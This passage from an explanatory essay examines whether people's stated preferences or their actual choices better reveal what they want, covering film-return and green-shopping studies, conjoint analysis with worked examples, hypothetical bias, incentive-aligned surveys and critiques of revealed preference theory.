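Customers kept "should" films longer. The model predicted that the same customer would hold *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. The researchers also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had ordered one after the other. When the first film was more of a "should" film than the second, customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when it was less of one. The true difference may be larger, since some customers must have watched the first film before the second arrived. Even so, customers mostly watched films in the order they had chosen.

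A customer might also put off a documentary for a good reason. Suppose a woman is tired on two evenings out of three. When she is fresh, a highbrow film is worth 10 to her and a lowbrow one 4. When she is tired, they are worth 3 and 5. A week ahead she can't know whether she will be tired, so she orders the highbrow film, which is worth more on average (5.3 against 4.7). She has no self-control problem, but on two evenings out of three she will rightly prefer the lowbrow film, because by then she knows that she is tired.

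Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that this kind of explanation is very hard to rule out. For a broad class of preferences, a change of choice proves inconsistency only if people always reverse their earlier ranking of two options. The woman reverses hers only when she is tired, so her choices would not prove inconsistency. The Quickflix reversals occurred in about one pair in eight, which is far below that standard. Milkman and colleagues point out that customers held worthy films for less extra time as they gained experience, and take this as a sign that customers were learning about a bias. But a customer who had learned how often she is tired in the evening might behave the same way.

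Other experiments suggest that new information is not the only reason people depart from their stated intentions. In one, described in Milkman and colleagues' review, Shiv and Fedorikhin asked participants to memorize a number and then offered them chocolate cake or fruit salad. Of those memorizing seven digits, 63 percent chose the cake, compared with 42 percent of those memorizing two. Memorizing a longer number leaves people less able to think about the choice without teaching them anything about cake, so the additional cake choices are probably a poor guide to what those people would prefer on reflection. Brownback, Imas and Kuhn, in *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, measured people's focus on the present with two questions that had real stakes, and found that the answers strongly predicted their food choices.

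### Which choice was the mistake?

Milkman and colleagues argue in their review that when someone's earlier and later choices conflict, the earlier one is usually right. The inconsistency alone doesn't show this. They reason that when a small change in the setting reverses people's choices, one of the settings must be causing an error, because the best option will usually be the same in both. They also argue that people err more often toward immediate pleasure. One piece of evidence is a 1997 survey in which 55 percent of respondents said they were behind on their savings goals and 6 percent said they were ahead.

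The tired viewer is a counterexample to the first step, since the best film for her depends on the evening. The savings survey compares people's behavior with their own stated goals, so it shows that they saved too little only if those goals are the right standard, which is the point in dispute.

Whether people accept a commitment, a way to make an earlier choice binding, may be an imperfect guide to which choice they prefer. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, tested commitment in two grocery delivery programs. Customers chose food in advance and could change their selection later, and many did. About half accepted an offer to make their advance choice final. The people who changed their selections most were less likely to accept, and the researchers suggest that those with the biggest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. A refusal may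 therefore reflect poor self-knowledge as much as a preference for the later choice.

Accepting a commitment does not clearly show what a person wants. In an experiment with 1,248 people, described in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered gym contracts with penalties for staying away. Many people signed up and exercised more as a result, but some signed up because they had mistaken beliefs or were unsure what the contract was worth to them.

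In these cases it helps to separate a person's forecast from the wish behind it. Bushong describes an experiment in which people chose how many tedious tasks to do for pay. They chose 5.7 fewer tasks when the work was for the same day than when it was for a later day. When predicting their future choices, they largely gave the higher numbers, as if they would feel no different on the day. Someone planning a workforce should correct these wrong predictions, but whether the participants would have been glad to do the extra work is a separate question.

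People can badly mispredict their own behavior even when they have money at stake. Bushong also describes a trial in India in which people at risk of high blood pressure could pay in advance for three visits to a doctor, plus a deposit that they would get back by attending. Depending on the contract, 62 to 77 percent of those who signed up never went. Bushong doubts that unexpected costs can explain so many failures, and suggests that people may have underestimated their own self-control problems or signed up under social pressure. Those who underestimated their self-control problems may well have wanted the care, while those who signed up under pressure may not have.

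People also abandon plans for reasons other than a present bias toward pleasure. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, by Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, uses brokerage records and experiments to compare people's plans for taking risks with what they later did. People planned to continue after gains and stop after losses, but they cashed in their gains early and kept gambling after losses. More people accepted a risk when they could bind themselves to their initial plan, which suggests that at least some of them trusted their plans more than their later decisions.

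### Green shopping

People most often accuse consumers of not meaning what they say about ethical and environmental shopping. In a 2015 Nielsen poll, 66 percent of respondents worldwide said they would pay more for sustainable products, yet these products had a tiny share of the market. Researchers disagree about whether the gap comes from insincere answers, the products' price and availability, or weak will.

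Much of the evidence comes from surveys in which people report both their intentions and their purchases. *Consumer’s (not so) Green Purchase Behavior* (2020) instead compared the intentions of shoppers approached in the aisle with their actual purchases. Shoppers' environmental attitudes had a negligible effect on what they intended to buy. Their intentions predicted what they bought, but had only a limited effect on how likely they were to choose a sustainable product.

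The shoppers were already at the shelf, so there was little time for them to forget their intentions or for their circumstances to change. Approval, price and habit are therefore more likely explanations, but they explain little about a shopper who can't find green products where she usually shops. Nguyen (2019), in *Green consumption*, proposed that people act on green intentions more often when green products are easy to find and when they believe their own purchases make a difference.

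Some people who say they buy green products are surely trying to look good, but others may be describing themselves as honestly as they can. Waste360's *Do Consumers Who Say They Prioritize “Green” Products Walk the Talk?* reports that researchers filmed shoppers loading their carts with plastic, contrary to what they had said, and that the shoppers seemed not to notice how much they were picking up. Stating a green intention may even make people less likely to act on it. Sheeran and Webb cite research showing that when other people notice an intention that is part of how someone wants to see herself, she may feel she already is that kind of person and no longer needs to act.

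Price is different because it can create a gap even when the survey answer and the purchase both reflect what the shopper prefers. She may prefer the greener detergent at equal prices but the ordinary one when it costs two dollars less. If the survey left out the price, it asked her about a different choice from the one she faced in the shop.

Weak will is the least convincing of the three as a general explanation. Someone who chooses salad over pizza benefits later from her own restraint, but a shopper who chooses an eco-friendly detergent has almost no effect on the air she will breathe. Present bias could explain why she doesn't buy it only if she expected some other later reward, such as pride, and gave it too little weight when choosing.

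A retailer could test these explanations. It could first lower the price of the greener detergent to match the ordinary one, to see how much of the gap is due to cost. If sales stayed low, it could help some shoppers make a plan such as "If I am at the detergent shelf, then I will pick up the greener one." This should help people who forget or buy out of habit, but do little for people who said they would buy it only to please the interviewer.

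## Conjoint analysis and choices without consequences

Unlike surveys that leave out the price, conjoint analysis includes it as a feature of the product. Respondents choose among whole products, and the researcher infers from their choices how much each feature matters to them. This comes close to a real purchase, except that respondents usually neither pay for what they choose nor receive it. Comparing these choices with ones that have consequences is therefore a fairly clean test of how answers change when nothing is at stake.

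### From choices to part-worths

Suppose a firm is designing headphones. It lists the features that might matter to buyers and, for each feature, the versions it could offer, which researchers call levels. Noise cancelling might be present or absent, the battery might last 20 or 40 hours, and the price might be anything from $80 to $150. The firm combines these levels into whole products and shows each respondent a series of choice sets, often a dozen or more. One set might look like this:

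| | A | B | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise cancelling | Yes | No | |
| Battery life | 20 hours | 40 hours | |
| Price | $120 | $100 | |

The respondent picks A, B or "none" if she would buy neither. The firm varies the combinations across the sets so that noise cancelling appears at high and low prices and with both batteries. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether people chose A for its noise cancelling or for something that always came with it.

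The analysis assumes that each product has a utility, a number for how much a person likes it, and that this is the sum of the product's part-worths. A part-worth is the utility that conjoint analysis assigns to one level of one feature. Suppose that having basic headphones is worth 2.0 more than having none, noise cancelling adds 1.0, the longer battery adds 0.4, and each dollar of the price takes away 0.02. If "none" has a utility of 0, then:

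- A has a utility of 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.02 × 120 = 0.6
- B has a utility of 2.0 + 0.4 − 0.02 × 100 = 0.4

People won't always choose A, because their choices also depend on passing moods, slips of attention and things the researcher didn't measure. The logit formula allows for this by turning utilities into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*V*<sub>B</sub>) + exp(*V*<sub>none</sub>)]

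Here *V* is an option's utility, and exp(*V*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *V*. The formula gives 1.82 / (1.82 + 1.49 + 1), or 42 percent, for A, 35 percent for B, and 23 percent for "none."

In practice the firm knows the choices and has to infer the part-worths, so a computer searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable. If people see only A and B and 55 percent choose A, the difference in utility must be the natural logarithm of 0.55 / 0.45, or about 0.2. A dozen choices are too few to estimate one person's part-worths precisely, so analysts usually estimate everyone's together and pull each person's values toward the group's.

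Estimating separate values for each person also reduces a known weakness of the formula. Suppose the firm adds a third pair of headphones that differs from A only in color. Applied to the market as a whole, the formula would predict that B's share falls from 35 to 24 percent, although most buyers of the new pair would presumably have bought A otherwise.

With only two options and no "none", the formula simplifies to:

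P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Developers commonly use the same formula to train reward models on comparisons, with the scores of two AI responses in place of the utilities of two products. Only the difference between the utilities matters. If A has a utility of 0.6 and B has 0.4, the model predicts that 55 percent of people will choose A, and the prediction is the same for 100.6 and 100.4. Choices between A and B can therefore show which one people prefer, but not whether they would want either. Conjoint researchers include "none" as an option partly to find that out.

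### What a feature is worth in dollars

Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a person would still buy. The researcher calculates it for a single feature by dividing the feature's part-worth by the utility lost per dollar of price. If noise cancelling adds 1.0 and each dollar lowers utility by 0.02, the feature is worth 1.0 / 0.02, or $50. For a whole product, the researcher compares buying it with buying nothing. A has a utility of 3.0 before price is counted, so willingness to pay for it is $150, the price that lowers its utility to 0, the utility of "none".

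Careless answers don't necessarily distort these amounts. If respondents click more or less at random, all the part-worths shrink by the same proportion. Halving every number in the example would make the predicted shares of A, B and "none" more equal, but noise cancelling would still be worth 0.5 / 0.01, or $50. The lack of consequences distorts the amounts when it affects some part-worths more than others.

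Price is an obvious candidate, because respondents don't actually pay for what they choose. If hypothetical questions shrink the price coefficient from 0.02 to 0.0165, the estimated value of noise cancelling rises from $50 to about $61 and that of headphones A from $150 to $182, which makes both estimates 21 percent too high.

People might also choose "none" too rarely when they don't have to pay. Suppose this raises the apparent value of basic headphones from 2.0 to 2.6 and changes nothing else. Headphones A would seem to be worth $180, but noise cancelling would still be worth $50. A firm could safely use these answers to decide which feature to add, but if it used them to forecast total sales, the forecast would be far too high.

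### Finding out what people would really pay

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay or choose and what they pay or choose when the decision has real consequences. Many researchers define it as overstatement, but Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, leave the direction open because it varies between fields. They quote a 2019 paper by Krčál and colleagues, which reports that most studies find travelers value saving time much less in hypothetical choices than in actual ones. A firm or government that routinely adjusted hypothetical answers downward would make this error worse.

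To measure the bias, researchers need to know what people would really pay. A shop's sales records show only who bought at the price on the tag, and someone who bought at $100 might have been willing to pay $140. Asking people to name a price and then charging them that amount doesn't work either, since anyone who wants a bargain will name a low price.

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, proposed in 1964, avoids this problem. A person states the most she would pay for a product, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the amount she stated, she must buy the product at that price; otherwise she can't buy it.

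Suppose headphones A are worth $150 to her. If she says $180 and the draw is $170, she has to pay $20 more than they are worth to her. If she says $120 and the draw is $130, she misses a purchase that would have left her $20 better off. A misstatement makes no difference when the draw doesn't fall between her true and stated amounts, so she can never gain by lying and may lose. A Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, gives people the same reason to be honest.

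*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 115 comparisons from 77 studies that had measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay for the same product or service. On average, the mean hypothetical amount was 21 percent higher than the mean real amount, though it was lower in 16 of the comparisons. The analysis left out two extreme results, including one with a hypothetical mean of $109 and a real mean of $12.

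### Why conjoint analysis did worse than direct questions

Some studies measured hypothetical willingness to pay by asking people directly, while others inferred it, mostly through conjoint analysis. Schmidt and Bijmolt's more surprising result was that the bias was about ten percentage points larger for the indirect methods, after adjusting for other differences between the studies.

Marketing textbooks had taught the opposite. Nagle and Müller, in a textbook that Schmidt and Bijmolt quote, warned that direct questioning "should never be accepted as a valid methodology". This view was reasonable because people rarely have to name their own price and find it hard to do. A direct question also makes them think about price more than they would in a shop, and may tempt them to answer low to keep prices down. Choosing among several products with price tags seems much more like shopping.

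Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest two reasons why conjoint analysis nevertheless did worse. People may make their first choice almost at random and then try to stay consistent with it, in which case their answers would look orderly without reflecting what the product is worth to them. They may also pay more attention to how the prices compare with one another than to the amounts themselves. Someone who sees headphones at $100, $120 and $150 may treat $100 as cheap, even if she wouldn't spend that much on headphones.

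Direct questions may also benefit from two errors that partly cancel out. People may name too high a figure because they won't have to pay it, but lower it a little in the hope of a bargain, which brings it closer to what they would really pay.

However, the comparison of the two methods was not entirely fair to conjoint analysis. In 106 of the 115 comparisons, researchers measured the real amount directly, for example with an auction or a lottery. Only nine used an indirect measure, so at least 21 of the 30 hypothetical results from indirect methods had a direct benchmark. In those cases, the form of the question changed along with the stakes, so the change of form may explain some of the extra bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt included the type of real measure in their full statistical model and found no clear effect, but nine cases are too few to rule one out.

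The size of the bias also depended heavily on the setting. The table gives their model's predictions. The first row is for everyday goods, a sample that included non-students, and an explanation of how the real auction or lottery worked. Each other row changes one of these conditions.

| Setting | Direct question | Indirect method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday goods | 9% too high | 19% too high |
| Specialty goods, which people search hard for | 28% too high | 40% too high |
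| Students only | 2% too low | 7% too high |
| Practice rounds before the real auction or lottery | 33% too high | 46% too high |

The last row is a little troubling. Practice should mainly affect what people bid when the money is real. If it does, the size of the bias depends partly on how well people understand the auction used as the benchmark. Studies with practice rounds may also have differed from the others in some way the model didn't account for.

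Most of what researchers know about hypothetical bias comes from benchmarks of this kind. In their review of choice experiments, Haghani and colleagues count 39 studies that compared hypothetical choices with experimental choices that had some real consequences. Only seven compared hypothetical choices with those people made in ordinary life, without a researcher influencing them. The 21 percent figure therefore mostly measures how answers change when an experimenter adds money, and the difference between a survey and a shop could be larger or smaller.

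### Choices that might count

If answers are biased because they have no consequences, researchers can give respondents a real stake in them, an approach called incentive alignment. For example, a researcher can make one randomly drawn choice binding. Any choice could be drawn, so respondents have a reason to treat them all as real.

Min Ding, Rajdeep Grewal and John Liechty tested this in 2005 at a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. Diners made a series of choices among dinner specials. For some diners every choice was hypothetical, while for others one choice, drawn at random, would be binding. The researchers estimated each diner's part-worths and used them to predict which dinner, if any, that diner would pick from a new menu of 20 when the choice was real. The share of correct predictions, called the hit rate, was 48 percent for diners whose earlier choices could be binding and 26 percent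 for the others. Guessing would have been right about 5 percent of the time.

In a second study, people chose from 30 snack combinations. The hit rate was 18 percent with incentive alignment and 13 percent without it. When the researchers also counted picks of the predicted second favorite as correct, the rates were 36 and 16 percent. Both studies were small. With about 27 diners in each group, the difference at the restaurant was roughly six people, and the difference in first-choice predictions for snacks was one or two.

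Later studies mostly found the same thing. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 earlier comparisons, including these two. In 17 of them, incentive alignment raised the hit rate, at least at first. For camcorders, it rose from 29 to 35 percent in a test during the interview, but two weeks later the two groups did equally well. The one exception was a study of movie streaming, where hypothetical choices already predicted 90 percent of real ones, which left little to improve. Even a one-in-500 chance that a choice would count raised the hit rate for smartwatches from 24 to 33 percent.

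Incentive alignment also makes the distinction between stated and revealed preferences less clear. If a diner knows that any of his answers may decide what he eats, his answers are at least partly choices with real consequences, even though the menu and the question are the same as in an ordinary survey. Someone who distrusts hypothetical answers can therefore add consequences to the questions instead of relying on records of past behavior.

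### When the product doesn't exist yet

A restaurant can cook any dinner on its menu, but an electronics firm can't build every product in a conjoint study just so that respondents can take one home. Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, offered a solution that needs only one real version of the product. It combines conjoint analysis with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery:

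1. The respondent chooses among many versions of the product, most of which may not exist.
2. The researcher estimates her part-worths and calculates from them how much she would pay for the version that does exist.
3. The researcher draws a random price. If it is no higher than the calculated amount, she buys the real product at that price.

Researchers use the respondent's choices to estimate how much she would pay, rather than asking her to state an amount. If she distorts her choices, she risks buying the product for more than it is worth to her or missing a good price. Ding shows that truthful answers form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning no respondent can expect to do better by answering untruthfully, given what she knows and how she expects the others to behave.

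Ding tested the mechanism with packages built around Apple's iPod music players. One participant in 50 had the chance to actually buy a package. The test was to predict which of 16 packages, if any, people would choose. With the mechanism, the share of correct predictions rose from 21 to 34 percent for the iPod shuffle and from 17 to 36 percent for the iPod nano, according to figures collected by Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues.

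The mechanism's drawback is that respondents have to trust a calculation they can't check. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues suspect that this weakens the motive to answer truthfully, especially when people have to wait for the result. They describe another method, by Dong and colleagues, which requires only a ranking of products. The researcher draws up a hidden list of at least two real products, uses the respondent's answers to predict how she would rank them, and gives her the top one if she wins. For weekend trips, this method raised the hit rate from 24 to 41 percent.

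Researchers can't use incentive alignment for some products. A firm can't hand out a prescription drug as a prize or deliver a product that it hasn't yet developed, and few market research budgets can cover free cars. When researchers have to rely on hypothetical questions, they can warn respondents beforehand that people tend to exaggerate, remind them of their budget or of the option to buy nothing, or ask them to swear to answer honestly. Haghani and colleagues conclude that such methods generally reduce the bias, though not equally well, and recommend that every choice experiment use at least one. Researchers can also correct the answers statistically afterward.

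### Better questions or real stakes

Standard conjoint analysis also wastes many of its questions. A vegetarian who must choose among three meat pizzas will pick "none" every time and reveal nothing about which vegetarian pizza she likes. Adaptive conjoint analysis adjusts the questions to each person's earlier answers. In the version Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues tested, a respondent first designs her ideal product from a list of priced features. She then says whether she would consider each of several similar products, and names any features she must have or would never accept. The remaining products go into a knockout tournament, in which she picks the best of a few at a time until one is left.

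In their pizza experiment, 278 people who ate pizza regularly took part in one of three kinds of interview and later chose one of 16 menus from a local restaurant. Everyone received a voucher for a pizza and the difference between its price and €15 in cash. Random guessing would have predicted 6 percent of the later choices. The standard interview with real stakes predicted 22 percent, the adaptive interview without stakes 33 percent, and the adaptive interview with stakes 49 percent.

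An online experiment on food processors also included the standard hypothetical interview, so it can separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the stakes. It assigned 422 people to the four kinds of interview and gave them a one-in-30 chance of winning a food processor and some cash. The table shows the average hit rate over three later choices. It also shows the average price, across all possible versions of the product, at which half the respondents would still buy according to their estimated part-worths.

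| Interview | Hit rate | Price at which half would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, hypothetical | 23% | €370 |
| Standard, real stakes | 32% | €357 |
| Adaptive, hypothetical | 38% | €193 |
| Adaptive, real stakes | 46% | €169 |

Real stakes improved the predictions for both kinds of interview but hardly changed the estimated price in the standard interview, whereas changing the questions nearly halved it. The standard estimates are also suspect because the highest price in those interviews was about €351, so both lie above anything respondents had considered. The experiment didn't test any of these prices against sales, but the lower ones are more believable, mainly because the adaptive interviews were better at predicting when people would buy nothing, and a product's estimated price depends on that prediction.

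Stakes and adaptive questions seem to help in different ways. Across the four experiments in the paper, people with something at stake spent about 5 percent longer on each question, which suggests they thought harder. Adaptive questions made choices more consistent, and in the food processor study people enjoyed them more. This may explain why using both gave better predictions than using either alone. It is less certain that adaptive questions help more than stakes. In an experiment with PlayStation bundles, the standard interview with stakes had a higher hit rate than the adaptive one without them. Across the three experiments that compared the two, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

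The adaptive interview can end with ordinary purchase-intention questions about some of the products. The researchers used these hypothetical answers to adjust the estimated utility of buying nothing, which helped correct a weakness in people's choices. The adjustment improved the hit rate by 12 percentage points in the PlayStation experiment, and by 5 points for food processors in the test that allowed people to buy nothing.

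### Correct rankings and correct amounts

A firm that only wants to set the right price may not need accurate estimates of what consumers would pay. *How Should Consumers' Willingness to Pay Be Measured* (Miller, Hofstetter and colleagues, 2011) compared four methods with actual purchases: a direct question, hypothetical conjoint analysis, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery and incentive-aligned conjoint analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 1,124 Swiss consumers to one of the four methods or to an online shop where they could actually buy the product, an inexpensive cleaner for things like computer keyboards.

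The lottery and incentive-aligned conjoint analysis could pass the researchers' tests against the shop's sales. The two hypothetical methods produced biased estimates of what people would pay, but Miller and colleagues found that they "may still lead to the right demand curves and right pricing decisions". Even with real stakes, people in the incentive-aligned groups were more sensitive to price than the shop's actual customers. People also chose "none" more often in incentive-aligned conjoint analysis than in the hypothetical version.

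Biased answers can still lead a firm to the right price, depending on the form of the bias. Suppose 100 people might buy a product that costs the firm $4 to make. The invented figures below show how many would buy at each price, with the firm's profit in brackets.

| Price | Actual buyers | Survey finds 50% too many buyers at every price | Everyone overstates the most they would pay by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
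| $8 | 50 ($200) | 75 ($300) | 57 ($228) |
| $10 | 40 ($240) | 60 ($360) | 48 ($288) |
| $12 | 24 ($192) | 36 ($288) | 40 ($320) |

The best price is really $10. If the survey overstates the number of buyers by 50 percent at every price, $10 still looks best, and the firm only overestimates its profit. But if everyone overstates the most they would pay by 20 percent, the 40 people who would really pay $10 all appear willing to pay $12. The firm would charge $12 and earn $192 instead of $240. Hypothetical answers alone don't show which of these errors a survey contains, so the firm needs evidence from real purchases before it can rely on them to set its price.

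Bias in conjoint estimates of what features are worth can similarly leave the ranking of the features intact but reverse the ranking of products with different prices. In the headphones example, noise cancelling is worth $50 and the longer battery $20. With the price coefficient from the hypothetical questions, they seem to be worth $61 and $24. Noise cancelling still comes first, so a firm that can afford to add only one of them, and would charge the same for either, would choose correctly. But if the firm wanted to charge an extra $55 for noise cancelling, it would wrongly predict from the hypothetical answers that most people would accept, since 1.0 − 0.0165 × 55 is more than zero. At the true coefficient most would turn it down, since 1.0 − 0.02 × 55 is less than zero.

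In one test in the food processor study, real respondents ranked six food processors, knowing that they were more likely to win the ones they ranked higher. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.29 for the standard interview when it was hypothetical and 0.31 when it had real stakes. For the adaptive interviews, it was 0.42 when hypothetical and 0.41 with real stakes. So stakes made almost no difference to how well the interviews predicted people's full rankings, although they did help predict which single product people would choose.

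Premise 1, that what people say is a poor predictor of what they do, therefore treats two failures as one, though they need different remedies. Hypothetical choices can overstate what people will pay and still contain useful information about which products they prefer. How much the overstatement matters depends on the decision. It may not matter to a product designer choosing between two features. But experts increasingly use conjoint analysis in patent cases to estimate the damages for a copied feature. If the award were the feature's value multiplied by the number of units sold, a 21 percent bias would make the damages 21 percent too high.

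## What choices can and cannot show about preferences

The conjoint studies calculated every hit rate by treating the real choice as the right answer. That makes sense for a restaurant that wants to predict which pizza people will order. But using the same standard to learn what people want assumes premise 2, that behavior is a better guide than statements when the two differ. Some economists would defend this premise on principle, whatever the cause of a particular mismatch.

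### The case for choices

Economists infer preferences from choices, a method they call the revealed-preference approach. A shopper who pays $100 for headphones gives up whatever else she could have bought with the money, so she has a reason to choose carefully that she doesn't have when answering a survey. Other people can also observe the purchase, so they don't have to trust her to know or admit what she likes.

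Revealed preference theory goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, economists of the 1930s explained demand by utility, which most of them thought nobody could measure. In 1938 Samuelson set out to derive the same laws of demand from observable choices alone. Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. Economists now use these functions to predict choices that people haven't yet faced.

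Some defenders go further and hold that in economics a preference is just a pattern of choice. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose arguments Beck discusses, sees an advantage in this view because economists need not take sides on how the mind works, and their theory applies however people reach their decisions. On this view premise 2 is nearly true by definition, but developers learn very little from it. If "what people want" just means "what people choose", it is still unclear whether giving people what they want would serve them well.

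Knowing why people choose what they do also helps predict what they will do next. In one of Thoma's examples, a woman drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. Beck points out that an observer who had seen her only on ordinary days would infer that she prefers coffee and wrongly predict that she would drink it before the meeting.

### The weak axiom

Samuelson's central condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Ties aside, it requires that a person who chooses A when B is available never chooses B when A is available. For a shopper with a budget, "available" means affordable.

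Suppose two travelers, Ann and Ben, choose among hotels A, B and C.

| Hotels on offer | Ann chooses | Ben chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | A |
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A and C | A | C |

Ann satisfies the axiom, and the ranking A, B, C explains all her choices. Ben violates it. He took A when he could have had C, and then took C when he could have had A, so no ranking explains what he did.

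If a researcher has seen a person's choice from every possible menu, and those choices satisfy the weak axiom, then some ranking fits them all. If some menus are missing, the weak axiom doesn't guarantee this. For example, someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but never faces all three at once, satisfies the weak axiom even though no ranking fits those choices. Houthakker's strong axiom rules out such cycles.

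Suppose Ben picks hotel A when A, B and C are on offer, but picks C when only A and C are. He may still have a good method. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe a traveler who first crosses out any hotel if another on the list has more stars and a lower price, and then picks his favorite from the rest. If B has more stars and a lower price than C, Ben crosses out C when all three are on offer and picks A because he prefers it to B. When B is not on offer, C stays on the list, and he picks it because he prefers it to A. Researchers can recover both steps from his choices, provided they assume that he follows a procedure of this kind.

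Ann's consistency doesn't prove that she gets what she wants, either. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person with clear desires who, through some mental fault, always picks the option that satisfies them least. His choices would satisfy the axiom, but economists who inferred a ranking from them would get his preferences in reverse order.

### Choices depend on beliefs

In another of Thoma's examples, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would be wrong, because the choice came from a preference combined with a false belief. The philosopher Daniel Hausman is among those who have pressed this objection. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he concludes that economists should abandon revealed preference, and that they never had to avoid talk of mental states to make economics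 testable.

Thoma replies that economists can describe the options as the chooser sees them, so that Sam chose "what looks like avocado". The description should include any feature whose believed presence or absence would change the choice. This is meant to bring in beliefs but leave out motives. Beck answers that a feature that would change someone's choice is a feature she cares about, so Thoma's descriptions still include motives.

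*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) offers a more practical reply, which is to let people bet. Suppose someone has just seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row, and now bets on tails even though a bet on heads would pay more. If she values money equally however the coin lands, she must believe that tails is more likely, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. Now suppose she can have blueberries on one outcome and huckleberries on the other, and she asks for blueberries on tails. An observer who knows about her mistake can infer that she prefers blueberries, because she chose them for the outcome she thinks is more likely. Her choices reveal both the mistake and the preference, but only given the assumption about how she values money.

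A person's choices alone don't determine both her preferences and her beliefs, so researchers have to assume something about one to infer the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer people's aims from what they do, one in economics and one in machine learning. By Rawat and Rust's count, if a person faces ten situations with two options in each, her choices supply 10 numbers from which to work out 211 unknowns describing her preferences and beliefs. Researchers usually assume that people's beliefs are correct. Sometimes they can assume the preferences instead. In one study of professional tennis, researchers assumed that servers want to win the game and used the direction of their serves to infer how they believed each serve affected their chances. Shoppers have no such agreed goal, so a researcher can't treat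 their aims as known.

Even when we know a person's beliefs are correct, the same choices may fit different aims. A man who has coffee every morning might enjoy drinking it or might only want to be alert. Both explanations predict the same behavior until someone offers him decaf. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that researchers can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching a person in two environments where actions have different enough consequences. A purchase record from one shop, with one set of products, often lacks that variation.

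### Courtesy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people make some choices out of good manners. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells his example of a guest who declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. This violates the weak axiom because she picks nothing over the apple in one case and the same apple over nothing in the other. But her reasoning is sound, and she may have wanted an apple both times.

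Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, argued that the revealed-preference approach assumes that choices reveal underlying preferences, so it can't claim to do without those preferences. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen added the idea of commitment, which means acting on principle even when another option would be better for oneself. For example, a man who loves a brand of chocolate may boycott it because of how the company treats cocoa farmers. A shop that inferred from his purchases that he disliked the taste might stop showing him similar chocolate from other makers, even though he would like to find some.

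Some economists regard Sen's arguments as harmless. Hédoin calls them neo-Samuelsonians in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*. One way to defend the weak axiom is to describe the options more finely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different acts, so the guest can rank them differently without contradiction. This works well enough for predicting what she will do. But a researcher who may redescribe options at will can explain away any violation, so the axiom no longer rules anything out. Beck discusses Roberto Fumagalli's proposal to allow a new description only if the person's preferences are sensitive to the difference. To find out whether the guest's preferences are, her host would have to vary the number of apples or ask her.

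### Defaults and the order of options

Two workers with the same pay and the same plans for old age may differ in whether they have a pension because their firms have different enrollment rules. One firm enrolls everybody unless they opt out, while the other requires workers to sign up. Neither worker may have given it any thought, so their enrollment isn't good evidence that one wants a pension and the other doesn't. Beshears and colleagues list such passive choice as one of five things that tend to separate people's choices from their actual interests. The others are complexity, lack of personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

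In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed inferring preferences only from choices that stay consistent when the default, the wording or the moment of choice changes. On their approach, A counts as better than B for a person if she never chooses B when A is available, under any of these conditions. If a worker joins the pension plan under one default and stays out under the other, neither option counts as better for her. But if she never picks the plan with the highest fees under either default when a cheaper one is available, the cheaper plan counts as better.

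This is a careful answer to the problem of framing, but it doesn't settle the cases where a firm's choice of default has the most effect. Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options, though the evidence of misunderstanding has to come from something other than the choices themselves, such as psychology.

Another answer is to record how the options appeared. Rubinstein and Salant consider a person who goes down a list and takes the first item that is good enough. Suppose she books hotel B from the list A, B, C and hotel C from the list C, B, A. A researcher who knows only which hotels were on offer will think she is inconsistent. If he also knows their order and how she chooses, he can tell that B and C are good enough for her and A is not.

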